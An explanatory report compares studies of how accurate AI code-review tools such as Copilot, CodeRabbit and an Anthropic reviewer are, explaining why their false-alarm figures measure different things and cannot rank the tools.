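A developer's response to a posted comment is further evidence of whether the comment was right. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (July 2026) covers 54,713 automated review comments on 341 Python projects. Its main measure is whether someone on the project marked the discussion as resolved.

| Tool | Comments | Marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
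| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

Developers can mark a discussion as resolved after fixing the fault or after deciding that there is none, and they can also fix a fault and leave the discussion open. The tools also comment on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's concerned documentation or alternative ways of writing the code, which can be easier to accept. The differences in the table are therefore weak evidence about which tool raises more false alarms.

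To find out why discussions stayed open, two of the researchers read 470 in which the developer who opened the pull request had replied. They grouped the replies by theme without fixing the categories in advance. Both categorized a sample of 200, and their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. In 114 discussions, the developer had accepted the comment. The developer said the code was deliberate in 112 and that the comment was wrong in 67. The rest included postponed work, unsettled discussions and requests for someone else to deal with the problem.

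Ease of acceptance also affects these figures. Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those that didn't. This was the strongest predictor the researchers examined, although all the features together predicted whether developers would act on a comment only slightly better than guessing. A ready-made change is easy to accept even when the flag is false, so a high acceptance rate could include some needless edits.

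### How developers answer CodeRabbit

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, instead studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used review tool that combines language models with more than 25 conventional code analysers. They collected 332,693 of its comments from 239 open-source projects, posted between its release in September 2023 and September 2025, and kept the 31,073 that a developer had replied to. Two researchers developed the categories on 297 comments, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-5.1 then labelled the rest. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.74 on the same scale.

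Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%. The other 7.3% started a discussion among the developers. The table gives the reasons for the 17,500 rejections.

| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The suggestion was outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
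| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

False alarms in the strict sense were 24% of the comments with replies (7,570 of 31,073). In one, CodeRabbit warned that a page would request more data forever. The developer replied that the server reports whether there is another page of data, and that the program stops when there isn't.

The 56.3% figure probably overstates how often developers rejected a comment. Under its instructions, GPT-5.1 counted a reply as a rejection unless the reply showed agreement or called on another person by name, so a developer's question to CodeRabbit could count as one. More importantly, about 91% of CodeRabbit's comments had no reply. Some developers will have fixed the fault without replying and others will have ignored a false alarm, but nobody knows the proportions.

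Lin and colleagues also examined what caused the false alarms. In 43.4% of them, CodeRabbit had misunderstood the code under review. In 43.0%, it lacked knowledge of how the system was meant to work, and in 10.3%, it had missed code in another file. If other tools make similar mistakes, a filter that relies on the diff, like OpenCodeReview's, could remove at most a little under half of the false alarms. Access to the whole repository would help with some of the others. But the intended design is often not written down, and an agent that disputes a flag would lack that knowledge too.

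The tool improved over the two years. The accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month, and the share of rejections for invalid suggestions fell.

The researchers then trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a tool could hold those back. The best had a precision of 68% and a recall of 87%, for an F1 of 0.76. This is only slightly better than predicting rejection every time, which gives an F1 of 0.72 if 56% of comments are rejected. At that rejection rate, out of every 100 comments, the trained model would hold back about 49 of the 56 that developers reject and 23 of the 44 that they accept or discuss. On the invented costs, this passes the test of 1.25 to 1, but it would still hide about half of the comments worth reading.

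The two studies seem to differ on developers' most common objection. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, developers defended a deliberate choice more often than they called a comment wrong, while with CodeRabbit they more often called the comment wrong. Part of the difference comes from how the studies categorize replies. The first study counts 37 replies as deliberate choices because the developer said the behaviour was correct and expected. Lin and colleagues might well have called those comments false alarms. Reclassifying them would give 75 deliberate choices and 104 wrong comments, the same order as for CodeRabbit.

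### Six figures that measure different things

These figures can't be used to rank the tools, because each measures something different. Under 1% of the findings from Anthropic's reviewer were marked incorrect, but that doesn't show it is more accurate than the others.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out or miscounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 1% | Findings that engineers marked incorrect | False alarms that nobody marked |
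| Trębacz and colleagues | 52.7% | Comments that led to a code change | Needless edits count as successes, and postponed repairs as failures |
| *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* | 55% to 73% | Discussions that someone marked as resolved | The reason for closing them |
| Lin and colleagues | 56.3% | Replies that rejected the comment | The 91% of comments without a reply |
| Li and colleagues | 7% to 38% | Comments that matched an expert-verified one | Correct comments that were not on the experts' list |
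| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | 22% | Comments with a claim that the diff doesn't support | Correct claims about other files |

Such figures can differ widely even for the same tool. Consider a hypothetical tool that posts 100 comments, of which 80 are genuine and 20 are false alarms. Developers change the code after 45 of the genuine comments and 5 of the false alarms, so 50% of the comments "led to a change". One person marks one comment as incorrect, so 1% are marked incorrect. Developers reply to ten comments and reject six of them, a rejection rate of 60%. An expert list for the same pull requests contains only 8 of the 80 genuine problems, so precision against the list is 8%. None of these four figures is close to the true false-alarm rate of 20%.

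Li and colleagues acknowledge that AACR-Bench counts a useful comment against a tool if no expert made it, so Claude Code's low precision there doesn't mean that over 90% of its comments were false. Kumar's SWE-PRBench avoids part of this problem by giving such comments a separate label. Anthropic's figure of under 1% uses a different measure and describes a different product. It comes from the separate service with its team of agents, while AACR-Bench tested Claude Code's local review command.

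To compare tools fairly, a team would have to run them on the same changes, randomly sample each tool's flags (including those its filter removed), and use the same procedure to decide whether each sampled flag is correct.

### Flags on code that passes its tests

Code that passes every test seems to offer a cleaner measure, since any flag on it would be a false alarm by definition. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) examines whether this is so, using a system in which one company's model writes code and another company's model audits it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and GPT-5.6 audited 150 that had passed an extensive set of hidden tests. GPT-5.6 read each function eight times and reported a serious fault at least once in 20 of the 150.

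Another model, which saw neither the tests nor the reference solution, then extracted any specific inputs mentioned in each report. Dong ran the function and the reference solution on those inputs. In 2 of the 20 cases, the two gave different results on an input that was not in the hidden tests. In 9, they agreed on every input. The other 9 reports contained no input that could be run.

Neither result is conclusive, because the specification may not cover those inputs and a fault could appear with other inputs. With only 20 cases, the share of such flags that reveal a real difference could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter. By the earlier standard for disputed flags, the nine reports without a usable input are unresolved, and counting all 20 as false alarms would be a guess.

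In a second experiment, Dong built 74 small packages of scientific results, each with a program, its inputs, a log of the run and a short report. The packages were meant to be free of faults, and all passed the automatic checks. The auditor flagged 12. An AI agent that ran the study for Dong read these flags one by one and found that 8 were right. In seven of the packages, the report said that the program had run on the values in a particular file, when the values were actually written into the command that called it. Two packages, including one of those seven, labelled a quantity as having no unit although the program's documentation gave one. The other four flags rested on wrong calculations or on a syntax error that wasn't there. Without the agent's review, all 12 flags would have counted as false alarms.

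The wording of the task can also create false alarms. In a third experiment, each program carried out one step of a larger scientific problem, but the task description opened with the whole problem. Over eight readings, the auditor flagged 69% of the programs that passed their tests, sometimes because they didn't solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the description to ask only for the single step, the auditor flagged 36% of the same programs, but it also caught fewer of the faulty programs, 73% instead of 88%.

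The false-alarm rate depends on which flags count, even when the code and the audits are the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also audited the short Python functions. It reported faults that it called serious enough to block the code in 3% of the sound functions and 4% of the defective ones. It reported faults of any severity in 34% of the sound functions and 59% of the defective ones. A company could therefore report a false-alarm rate of 3% or 34% for the same auditor, but if only blocking faults count, the auditor misses nearly every defect.
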